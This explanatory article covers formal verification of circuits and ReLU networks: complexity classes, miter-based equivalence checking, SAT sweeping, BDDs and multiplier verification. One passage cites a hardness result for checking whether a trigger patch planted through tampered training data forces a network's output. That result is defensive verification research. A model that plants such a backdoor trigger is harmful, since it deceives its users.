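# Formal verification of circuits and neural networks, and its computational limits

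## Circuits, networks and the classes of hard problems

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets a stated requirement on every input it can receive. Processor makers invested heavily in it after a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium became known in 1994. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line design.

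Testing, the older way to gain confidence in a design, means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. One failed test proves a fault, but a passed test covers only the input tried. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, so it has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take more than 580 years. A neural network that reads real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, even with one input unit. A claim about every input therefore has to come from reasoning about how the design works inside. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly lists formal verification separately from testing and from adversarial attack and defence, in which people search for inputs that fool a network and harden it against them.

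### Boolean circuits and ReLU networks

A Boolean circuit is an acyclic network of logic gates that maps input bits to output bits. Each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT. Acyclic means that no signal loops back to a gate it has already passed through, so one pass from inputs to outputs evaluates the whole circuit. The circuit's output depends only on the current input because it has no memory.

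Verification programs often first convert a circuit into an and-inverter graph, in which every node is a two-input AND and any connection may carry an inverter (a NOT). AND and NOT are enough to build every Boolean function. For instance, x OR y is NOT (NOT x AND NOT y). The conversion is quick, and later steps only have to handle one type of gate.

Exclusive or, written XOR, outputs 1 exactly when its two input bits differ. An and-inverter graph for it needs three AND nodes:

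a = x AND y
b = (NOT x) AND (NOT y)
output = (NOT a) AND (NOT b)

The first node detects that both bits are 1, the second that both are 0, and the last outputs 1 when neither has happened.

A ReLU network works with real numbers instead of bits. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer by a matrix A of weights, a vector b of biases and an activation function f. The layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b), and a network is a chain of such layers. In a ReLU network, f is either the identity or the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear. Flat surfaces divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

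Two ReLU units compute the distance between two numbers:

|x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

When x and y are 0 or 1, this distance is the same as XOR.

| x | y | a | b | circuit output | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

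A ReLU network can reproduce any circuit, not just XOR. For bits, x AND y equals ReLU(x + y − 1), and NOT x equals 1 − x, which the next unit can absorb into its weights and bias. An and-inverter graph can therefore be turned into a ReLU network that has one unit per AND node and agrees with the graph on every input made of zeros and ones. For the graph above, this gives a = ReLU(x + y − 1), b = ReLU(1 − x − y) and the output ReLU(1 − a − b). Networks should thus be at least as hard to verify as circuits, though the full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.

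### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

A verifier checks a design against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the design must do. A counterexample is an input on which the design violates the specification. Whether the two XOR networks are equivalent depends on the specification. Both meet the specification "for every x and y in {0, 1}, the output is x XOR y". They violate the specification "the two networks give the same output for all real x and y between 0 and 1". A counterexample is x = y = ½, where the distance network outputs 0 and the translated circuit outputs 1.

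Bollig gives another pair of networks with the same shape. One computes the larger of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). The other has less tidy weights, of the sort that training might produce. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. These are all within 0.25 of the maximum, but that bound doesn't hold for every input. For (0, 1000), Bollig's weights give 997.27, an error of 2.73, and the error keeps growing for still larger inputs.

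For many trained networks, nobody can write a full definition of correct behavior. Bollig remarks that a person who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network. Verifiers therefore check narrower properties. Robustness requires an image classifier to give the same class to every image within a small distance of a given image. A fairness property may require a loan decision to stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes.

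A verifier is sound if it never declares a faulty design correct, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. A program that answers "unknown" for every design is sound but useless. Trying all 2^64 inputs of the adder is both sound and complete, but too slow to be practical. Complexity theory studies whether every design can be verified much faster than by exhaustive search.

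### The classes of hard problems

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the resources an algorithm needs to answer them grow with the length of the input, called the instance. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the instance's length. A typical problem in P is deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on a particular input, which takes one pass through the gates.

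NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. One example is deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. Such an input is itself the evidence, and evaluating the circuit once confirms it. Finding one can be harder, since n input bits allow 2^n candidates. The corresponding problem for logical formulas, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true.

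For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has short evidence. For example, if the question is whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input, a single input with output 1 shows that the answer is no.

This is why searching for a violation is an NP question and proving safety is a coNP question. A counterexample is the evidence that some input breaks the specification. Asking whether every input satisfies the specification is the same question with the yes and no answers swapped.

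For ReLU networks the argument needs a little more care, because a counterexample may contain real numbers with infinitely many digits, which no one can write down. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), a paper on networks only four units wide, relies on the fact that if a counterexample exists, there is also one made of fractions of moderate length, on which a checker can evaluate the network exactly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses the states of the ReLU units as the guess. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, passing its value through. Fixing every unit's state reduces the network to one linear function on a region defined by linear inequalities. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether that region contains a violation.

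A specification for the distance network might require that the output never exceed 0.9 when x and y lie between 0 and 1. When the first unit is on and the second is off, the output is x − y and the region is x ≥ y. A linear program that searches this region for a point with x − y > 0.9 returns (1, 0), which violates the specification. Two units have only four on-off patterns, but a thousand units have 2^1000. A single pattern can be enough to confirm a violation, while a proof of safety has to rule out a violation under every pattern. No known form of short evidence works for every safe network, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

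To compare problems, theorists use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would also solve A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class itself. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use a classic reduction from circuits to formulas. It introduces a new variable z for the output of each gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y it adds the clauses

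(NOT x OR z), (NOT y OR z), (x OR y OR NOT z)

which hold together exactly when z equals x OR y. Other gates get similar clauses, and a last clause demands that the circuit's output be 1. The formula grows only in proportion to the circuit, and an assignment satisfies it exactly when the circuit outputs 1 on the corresponding input.

Some verification questions lie beyond NP and coNP. Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y a quickly checkable condition holds?" In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) gives the security example of deciding whether some small patch of pixels makes a network choose one particular class for every image carrying the patch. An attacker who tampered with the training data may have planted such a patch. Wurm proves the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks when the pixel values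 come from a finite list. Even when the patch is given, checking that it works on every image is a coNP question.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the instance, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether a circuit with memory, started in a given state, can ever reach a forbidden state. If the circuit has n bits of memory, the run to that state may take up to 2^n steps, but a program that follows the run needs to store only the current state and a step counter.

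The class ∃ℝ, read "exists R", consists of all problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) compares it with NP, which in the same way captures statements of the form "there exist values such that ..." over 0 and 1. Using real numbers affects what can be written down as evidence of a solution. For example, the system x + y = 3, xy = 1 has a solution, but x and y are (3 ± √5)/2, which cannot be written as fractions. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) places the class between NP and PSPACE, but its exact position is open. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, collected problems complete for the class, particularly from computational geometry, graph drawing and game theory.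 Wurm adds the problem of deciding whether errors in a network's stored weights, within stated limits, can push the output into an unsafe range. When the weights are fixed, unknowns are multiplied only by constants. When the weights are also unknown, unknowns are multiplied together and the equations are no longer linear. This alone makes the problem ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks without any ReLU units.

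W[t]-hardness concerns problems in which one number, the parameter, may stay small while the rest of the instance grows. The standard example is deciding whether, among n people, there are k who all know one another. Checking every group of 10 among 1,000 people means checking about 2.6 × 10^23 groups. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes the kind of algorithm one would hope for, with a running time of F(k) · n^c, where the exponential growth is confined to F(k) and c is the same for all k. If F(k) were 2^k and c were 1, the same search would take about a million steps. Researchers believe that no W[t]-hard problem has such an algorithm. The letter t numbers the levels of a sequence of classes, and the acquaintance problem is complete for W[1]. In network verification, a natural parameter is the number of inputs. If verification is W[t]-hard for that parameter,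 it could take impractically long on large networks even when they have few inputs.

### What a hardness theorem rules out

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. The same holds for coNP-hard problems, since a fast algorithm for deciding safety would also decide whether a violation exists. P ≠ NP is unproven, though nearly everyone in the field believes it. Anthropic has published a proof of an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP and credits the proof to an internal Claude model. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the paper leaves the original question open and that no human mathematician had checked the proof at the time of the report.

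The theorem does not imply that any particular instance is hard. For a single circuit and a single specification, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer immediately. Hardness only makes sense for an infinite family of instances, and it concerns the worst of them at each size. A circuit with 20 inputs has about a million cases, which a laptop can check quickly. SAT solvers settle many large industrial formulas although SAT is NP-complete. Wurm notes that problems complete for higher classes, such as Σ₂ᵖ, may also have easy instances.

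*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) studies networks with independent random noise added to every weight and bias. In Wurm's summary, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The hardness therefore does not depend on finely tuned weights. However, the hard networks still encode logical formulas by construction, and the theorem does not settle how hard it is to verify networks produced by ordinary training.

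P ≠ NP also leaves open how much more than polynomial time a hard problem needs. To address that question, researchers long relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three terms, in 2^(εn) steps for n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm with an exponent of order n log log n / √(log n), which is below εn for every ε > 0 once n is large enough. Molter still writes "if the reported bounds hold", and The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review.

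Brunner and colleagues treat the Exponential Time Hypothesis as refuted and rely instead on a weaker one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It states that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, and the new algorithms do not contradict it. Many earlier lower bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent. Under this hypothesis, the bound for a new problem depends on how much the reduction enlarges the formula. If a formula of size s becomes an instance of length n, where n is about s², the reduction rules out only algorithms that run in 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps for some ε > 0. Classifications such as NP-complete or Σ₂ᵖ-complete never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

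The new algorithms also have no bearing on designs that anyone will build. Bounds of this kind describe how running time grows with input size, and the size at which a slower-growing method becomes faster can be enormous. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm in the family it studies gains anything on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

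## Checking that two circuits compute the same function

A chip design passes through many versions before manufacture. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and a synthesis program turns the description into gates, then rewrites the gates to make the circuit smaller, faster or more power-efficient. Any rewrite could introduce a fault, so engineers compare the new circuit, called the implementation, with a version they trust, called the golden design. The implementation meets its specification if both circuits give the same outputs on every input.

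Two circuits for XOR will serve as the example. With ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT, they are

A: (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y)
B: (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬(x ∧ y)

Circuit A outputs 1 when x alone or y alone is 1. Circuit B outputs 1 when at least one of x and y is 1 and they are not both 1. Testing all four input combinations would show whether these circuits compute the same function, but the steps below are the same for circuits with thousands of inputs.

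### The miter and its clauses

A miter is a circuit that feeds the same inputs to two designs and outputs 1 exactly when they disagree. If each design has one output, the miter consists of both designs and an XOR gate that compares their outputs. Designs with several outputs need one XOR gate per pair of corresponding outputs and an OR gate that combines the results. A miter for two 32-bit adders, each with 33 output bits, has 33 XOR gates for comparing outputs. The designs are equivalent if no input makes the miter output 1.

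SAT solvers read clauses, so the next step is the Tseitin translation, the gate-by-gate method that the previous section showed for an OR gate. It gives every internal signal a name:

p = x ∧ ¬y, q = ¬x ∧ y, f = p ∨ q
r = x ∨ y, s = x ∧ y, g = r ∧ ¬s
m = f XOR g

Each gate then becomes a few clauses.

| Signal | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p | (¬p ∨ x), (¬p ∨ ¬y), (p ∨ ¬x ∨ y) |
| q | (¬q ∨ ¬x), (¬q ∨ y), (q ∨ x ∨ ¬y) |
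| f | (f ∨ ¬p), (f ∨ ¬q), (¬f ∨ p ∨ q) |
| r | (r ∨ ¬x), (r ∨ ¬y), (¬r ∨ x ∨ y) |
| s | (¬s ∨ x), (¬s ∨ y), (s ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y) |
| g | (¬g ∨ r), (¬g ∨ ¬s), (g ∨ ¬r ∨ s) |
| m | (¬m ∨ f ∨ g), (¬m ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g), (m ∨ ¬f ∨ g), (m ∨ f ∨ ¬g) |

A final clause, (m), requires A and B to give different outputs. The formula has 9 variables and 23 clauses, and it is satisfiable exactly when A and B differ on some input. The extra variables keep the formula short. For example, expressing the parity of n bits (1 when an odd number of them are 1) takes 2^(n−1) clauses without extra variables and about 4n with them.

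### Conflict-driven search

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable and derives any values the clauses then force for other variables. When a clause fails, the solver traces the failure back to the guesses that caused it and adds a new clause that forbids that combination.

The solver starts on the formula above with m = 1. Suppose it guesses x = 1. The clauses (¬q ∨ ¬x) and (r ∨ ¬x) then force q = 0 and r = 1. Next it guesses y = 1, which forces p = 0 and s = 1. These values force f = 0 and g = 0, so the clause (¬m ∨ f ∨ g) fails. The only guesses that led to this failure were x = 1 and y = 1, so the solver learns the clause (¬x ∨ ¬y).

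The solver keeps x = 1, and the new clause forces y = 0. Both f and g then become 1, which violates another clause for m, and the solver learns (¬x). With x = 0, the guess y = 1 also makes f and g equal, so the solver learns (¬y). The last possibility, x = y = 0, fails too, and there is no guess left to revise, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the circuits are equivalent.

With two inputs, this amounts to trying all four cases. In a larger circuit, a learned clause may involve only a few variables. It then rules out one combination of their values, whatever values the other variables take.

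### SAT sweeping

SAT sweeping looks for intermediate results that the two designs share and merges them, instead of giving a solver the whole miter at once. *SMT-Sweep* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists its ingredients as structural hashing, simulation and SAT checks. Structural hashing merges gates of the same type that have the same inputs, which needs no proof. Simulation runs both circuits on random inputs and finds pairs of signals that always agree or always disagree on those inputs. A SAT solver then has to confirm or refute each candidate pair.

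Suppose the first two random inputs (x, y) for the XOR circuits are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Signal | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After these two inputs, r, f and g look equal, p and q look opposite, and s looks like a constant 0. The solver tests whether r equals f with a small miter over those two signals and finds the counterexample (1, 1). Simulating that input also refutes the guesses about p, q and s, but now s looks opposite to f and g, and r looks like a constant 1. Another counterexample, (0, 0), refutes both of these new guesses. The only remaining guess is that f equals g, which the solver proves before merging the two signals.

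Without a proof, agreement between two circuits on tested inputs is only evidence that they compute the same function. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) measures the strength of this evidence by counting the functions that still fit the observations. For example, if we know only that a two-input function outputs 1 on exactly two of its four input combinations, six functions fit, including XOR.

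Merging helps in longer circuits. For example, two designs might compute the parity of 64 bits through a chain of 63 XOR stages, each adding one more bit, with every stage built like circuit A in one design and like circuit B in the other. The sweep proves the first stages equal, which is a problem with two inputs, and merges their outputs. The second stages then receive the same two signals in both designs, so proving them equal is also a two-input problem. Continuing from inputs to outputs, the sweep needs 63 proofs as small as the one above, whereas a direct check is a single problem with 2^64 possible inputs.

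Sweeping tools also limit the work they do on each candidate pair. Yang and colleagues' program skips pairs of expressions that differ too much in size and caps the number of solver calls. Leaving a pair unmerged may slow the check later, but it cannot make the final verdict wrong. If the sweep reaches the outputs without merging them, the solver works on what remains of the miter.

### Why industrial pairs are often easy

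In most pairs that engineers check, a synthesis program derived one circuit from the other. Much of its rewriting replaces a few gates with a more efficient group and leaves the functions of the surrounding signals unchanged, so the two circuits have matching internal points. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, attribute the ease of such checks to these points, which synthesis can also destroy.

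The carry bit of an adder shows how. Two common formulas for it are

(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a XOR b))
(a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ (a ∨ b))

The signals a XOR b and a ∨ b differ when a and b are both 1, but the outputs still agree because a ∧ b already makes the carry 1. A sweep finds no signal in the second circuit equivalent to a XOR b, so it has to prove the carries equal without that match. This is easy for one carry bit, but if synthesis makes many such changes, the unmatched regions grow and so do the proofs.

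In the parity example, the second design might combine the 64 bits in a shuffled order. Its intermediate signals are then parities of different groups of bits, and almost none of them matches a signal in the first design. CDCL copes badly with what is left. It can need exponentially long refutations for systems of XOR equations, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, point out, while Gaussian elimination solves the same systems in polynomial time. Zhu and colleagues give an example that includes the equations

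x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃ XOR x₅ = 1
x₂ XOR x₃ XOR x₅ = 1

Adding the equations cancels three variables and leaves x₁ = 0. A solver that processes one clause at a time cannot determine x₁ here until the other three variables have values.

Zhu and colleagues try to restore the lost similarity before the solver starts. Their program groups the gates of both circuits into lookup tables with two to four inputs each. It works back from the outputs and chooses tables for the two circuits together, so that signals likely to match become inputs or outputs of tables and remain available to the solver. It also runs Gaussian elimination on regions dense in XOR gates and adds the resulting equations to the circuit.

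They tested the new mapping on industrial pairs and on pairs made from public designs, some with deliberate faults, allowing one hour per problem on one processor core. With the mapping, the general-purpose solver CaDiCaL solved 1,723 problems, up from 1,530. Kissat, another general-purpose solver, rose only from 1,729 to 1,731, but its average time fell from 494 to 42 seconds, counting each unsolved problem as two hours. An engine listed as CEC, the usual abbreviation for combinational equivalence checking, solved 1,735 problems either way, and its average time fell from 277 to 93 seconds. On this collection, the mapping therefore mostly saves time for the strongest tools. Weaker solvers made the large gains in problems solved, such as CSAT, which rose from 373 to 996.

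### Equivalence is coNP-complete

In practice, equivalence is easier to check when the two circuits are similar, but no known method is fast on every pair. Deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, and the proof is short.

The problem belongs to coNP because an input on which the circuits differ is short evidence for a "no" answer.

Checking equivalence is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula F is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-complete because it is SAT with the answers swapped. The reduction converts F into a circuit with one gate per connective and compares it with a circuit that always outputs 0, such as x ∧ ¬x. The two circuits are equivalent exactly when F is unsatisfiable, because any assignment that satisfies F makes its circuit output 1. A fast equivalence checker would therefore decide unsatisfiability quickly for every formula. The miter gives the reverse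 reduction, from equivalence to unsatisfiability, so the two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

### Circuits with restricted gates

The proof allows circuits with any gates. In *Complexity Classifications for Different Equivalence and Audit Problems for Boolean Circuits*, Böhler, Creignou and colleagues (2012) study circuits restricted to certain types of gates. They use Emil Post's catalogue of all the classes of Boolean functions closed under composition. For each problem, they give efficient algorithms for some sets of gates and prove hardness for all the others.

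Circuits made only of XOR gates are easy to compare. Every signal in them is the parity of some set of inputs, and a program can work out that set gate by gate. Two circuits are equivalent when their corresponding outputs have the same sets. The same method works for circuits made only of OR gates or only of AND gates.

Satisfiability is trivial for circuits built only from AND and OR gates. Changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, so it is enough to check whether the circuit outputs 1 when every input is 1. Böhler and colleagues cite a 1979 theorem by Harry Lewis that satisfiability is NP-complete only if the available gates can build x ∧ ¬y, which AND and OR cannot.

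Equivalence stays coNP-complete all the same. Take a formula F made of clauses over x₁, …, xₙ, and replace every ¬xᵢ in it with a new input yᵢ. Call the result F′, which contains no NOT. Define

C = (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∨ yₙ)
D = (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ)

and compare the circuit (F′ ∧ C) ∨ D with the circuit D. They can differ only where F′ and C are 1 and D is 0. There, exactly one of xᵢ and yᵢ is 1 for each i, so yᵢ is ¬xᵢ and the values of the xᵢ satisfy F. The two circuits are thus equivalent exactly when F is unsatisfiable, although neither contains a NOT gate.

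Böhler and colleagues also classify the audit problem, which is to decide whether a circuit has a frozen variable or can never output 1. A variable is frozen if the circuit can output 1 and the variable has the same value in every input that produces a 1. For example, in x ∧ (y ∨ z), x is frozen at 1, while y and z can each be 0 or 1. In chip testing, a frozen variable can be a sign that a manufacturing defect has left a wire stuck at one value.

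For a circuit with n inputs and only AND and OR gates, n + 1 evaluations solve the audit problem. The first sets every input to 1. Each of the others sets one input to 0 and leaves the rest at 1, and that input is frozen if the output drops to 0. Auditing is therefore easy for these circuits, even though checking equivalence is hard. With all gates allowed, auditing means testing, for each input and each of its two values, whether fixing the input to that value makes the circuit unsatisfiable.

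### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram, or BDD, is a graph that represents a Boolean function. It can be pictured as a tree that tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order and ends in 0 or 1, with all identical parts merged and any test removed if its two branches lead to the same place. For a given order of the inputs, every function has exactly one such graph.

For XOR with x first, the graph has one node that tests x and two that test y. Circuits A and B both produce this graph. Programs store each distinct node only once, so the two outputs point to the same node, and comparing them takes a single step.

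The work lies in building the graph. A program never writes out the full tree. It goes through the circuit gate by gate and combines the BDDs of each gate's inputs, at a cost that can grow with the product of their sizes. These sizes depend heavily on the variable order. Consider

(a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ bₙ)

If the diagram tests a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on, it has 2n + 2 nodes. If it tests all the a's before any of the b's, it needs 2^(n+1) nodes because it has to record which a's were 1. For n = 20, the counts are 42 and 2,097,152. Finding the best order is NP-hard, and for some functions, including the middle output bits of a multiplier, every order gives an exponentially large graph. Böhler and colleagues note that satisfiability takes polynomial time on a BDD, but a circuit is usually a far more compact description of the same function.

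BDDs handle parity well. The BDD for the parity of 64 bits has 127 test nodes under any variable order, and the BDD for every intermediate parity is smaller. BDDs can therefore almost immediately check the shuffled parity chains on which sweeping fails.

### Choosing a method

BDDs suit blocks with few inputs and functions known to have small diagrams, such as parity, comparison, and addition when the variable order alternates the bits of the two numbers. They are also convenient when a program compares the same function with many others. SAT sweeping is the usual choice for large gate-level circuits where one version was derived from the other. Thornton regards equivalence checking as settled in practice by SAT sweeping and computer algebra. Computer algebra is mainly useful for multipliers and other arithmetic circuits.

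Word-level sweeping is worth trying when the designs still contain multi-bit numbers and tables, before synthesis breaks them into gates. At that level, a 3-bit adder with a carry input is two addition nodes instead of a collection of AND gates. Yang and colleagues' program SMT-Sweep applies the sweeping steps to such nodes and confirms candidate matches with an SMT solver, a relative of SAT solvers that also handles fixed-width arithmetic and arrays. When the specification fixes some inputs, for example to select one operation of a processor, the simulation uses those values and can find matches that hold only for them. The program also compares constant lookup tables entry by entry, without calling the solver.

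Yang and colleagues ran SMT-Sweep on eleven problems with a limit of one hour. They compared it with the sweeping command of ABC, an open-source synthesis and verification program from Berkeley, and with the SMT solver Bitwuzla working on the whole problem at once. SMT-Sweep was on average 44 times faster than ABC and 69 times faster than Bitwuzla (geometric means). For the six problems that were equivalence checks, the published times give average speed-ups of about 99 over ABC and 1,200 over Bitwuzla. The other five problems checked stated properties of a design, and SMT-Sweep was only about twice as fast as Bitwuzla on them because the formulas contained little to merge. These speed-ups are lower bounds, since the calculation uses the full hour whenever a tool ran out of time.

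One of the six problems compares two implementations of the AES encryption standard. Sweeping cut the formula from 6,396 nodes to 3,762 and finished in 4 seconds, while ABC took 816 seconds and Bitwuzla did not finish. Which nodes merge matters more than how many. When comparing a multiply-and-divide unit with a reference multiplier, the program removed only 19 of 94 nodes and finished in under a fifth of a second, while Bitwuzla broke the words into bits and ran out of time. Eleven problems are too few to predict the speed-up on another design.

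### Solvers written for one kind of problem

Green and colleagues tested whether a SAT solver performs better when it is built for one kind of formula. They had a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, write new solvers for each of 189 families of benchmark formulas. They gave the agent 80% of each family as training formulas and used the other 20% for validation. The agent made one attempt per family for each of three formats for recording proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable (GRAT, DPR and VeriPB). The baseline for each family was whichever of four recent SAT Competition winners did best on the training formulas, and every run had a 600-second limit.

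The new solvers scored better than the baseline in 121 of the 189 families. On average they were 12 times better, or 5 times better when proof-checking time was included. The results for circuit equivalence are mixed. The table shows how many validation formulas each solver settled in three of the relevant families.

| Family | Validation formulas | Baseline | GRAT | DPR | VeriPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
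| circuit-equivalence-checking | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| equivalence-checking | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| miter | 105 | 74 | 46 | 15 | 39 |

The gain in the first row comes from at most two formulas, and the VeriPB solver did worse than the baseline there. Of the three families, only the miter family has a sizeable sample, and the general-purpose baseline solved far more of its formulas than any specialized solver did.

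The solver that settled 3 of 4 used the familiar method of reconstructing the circuit from the clauses and then running SAT sweeping on it. The baseline solvers are built for formulas of any origin, so a tool that starts from the circuit itself is a closer comparison. Green and colleagues compared specialist solvers, trained on formulas from two open hardware projects, with ABC's equivalence checker.

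On 32 new circuit pairs from OpenROAD-flow-scripts, a collection of example designs and scripts, the specialist was 2.8 times as fast as ABC, and 1.2 times as fast when it also had to check its proofs, which ABC did not do. On eight of the 16 new pairs from OpenTitan, a security chip project, the specialist was 3.5 times as fast, or 2.2 times with proof checking. It rejected the other eight, circuits that add up 32 inputs or find their maximum, as unsupported, while ABC finished all 16.

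## Checking multipliers and other arithmetic circuits

SAT sweeping relies on matching internal signals, so it often fails on multipliers. Engineers can build a multiplier in many ways, and two correct designs may have very few internal signals in common.

### Why correct multipliers differ inside

A multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. The first stage forms the partial products, in the simplest case with one AND gate for each pair of input bits. The partial product xᵢ ∧ yⱼ has weight 2^(i+j) and belongs to column i + j. The second stage adds the columns, passing carries to the left, until only two rows of bits remain. An array multiplier adds one row at a time, while a Wallace tree adds rows in groups of three, in parallel. The third stage adds the last two rows with an ordinary adder. Booth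 encoding changes the first stage by handling several bits of one input together, which produces different partial products.

Suppose a column contains four bits p, q, r and s. One design feeds p, q and r into a full adder, a small circuit that counts the 1s among three bits and outputs the count as a carry bit and a sum bit. It then adds s to the sum bit. Another design starts with q, r and s and adds p afterwards. For p = q = 1 and r = s = 0 they give:

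| Order of addition | First carry | Second carry | Final sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r, then s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| q, r, s, then p | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both designs pass one carry to the next column, but on different wires. The number of carries is always the same in both designs, but neither carry in one equals either carry in the other. The next column then adds different bits, so the mismatch spreads to the left.

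Chen and colleagues measured how the reference design's architecture affects the time needed to check an optimised 64-bit multiplier. The multiplier had an array in its second stage and a Brent–Kung adder, a fast parallel design, in its last. Checking it against a reference with the same architecture took 3 seconds. Using a simple ripple-carry adder in the reference added almost no time, but the check took 232 seconds with a Kogge–Stone adder and 5,083 seconds with a carry look-ahead adder. When the reference had a different second stage, all three checks they tried timed out.

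### BDDs for multiplication

A multiplier's BDD depends only on the function and the variable order, so the circuit's architecture would not matter if the BDD were small enough to build. But Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved that the BDD for the middle output bit grows exponentially with the bit width n under every variable order.

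To see why, suppose the second number is fixed and has exactly two 1s. The product is then the sum of two shifted copies of the first number, x, and each column adds two bits of x that lie a fixed distance apart. The middle output bit depends on whether these pairs produce a carry that reaches it. For any variable order, we can choose the distance so that, when the diagram has tested half the bits of x, a number of pairs proportional to n have one bit tested and the other untested. The diagram needs separate nodes for the different combinations of tested bits, as it did for (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ bₙ) when all the a's came first.

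*Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2017) cites a later lower bound of order 2^(n/4) by Beate Bollig and Philipp Woelfel. It holds even for diagrams that may test the inputs in a different order along each path. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is about 65,000 nodes for n = 64 and 4.3 billion for n = 128.

### Short proofs that solvers do not find

When a CDCL solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, the clauses it has learned form a resolution proof. Each step of the proof derives (A ∨ B) from two clauses (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), and the last step derives a contradiction. A solver therefore needs at least about as many steps as the shortest resolution proof.

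In 2016 Armin Biere, a leading developer of SAT solvers, conjectured that even the identity xy = yx requires exponentially long resolution proofs for multiplier circuits. He had reported that no known technique could check this identity above 16 bits, or x(y + z) = xy + xz above 12 bits, when these identities were encoded as clauses.

Beame and Liew disproved the conjecture. For array, diagonal and Booth multipliers, they constructed polynomial-size resolution proofs of both identities and of all other degree-two identities. For Wallace trees, their proofs have quasipolynomial size, n^(O(log n)), which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The same method proves two multipliers equivalent when both start from the usual partial products.

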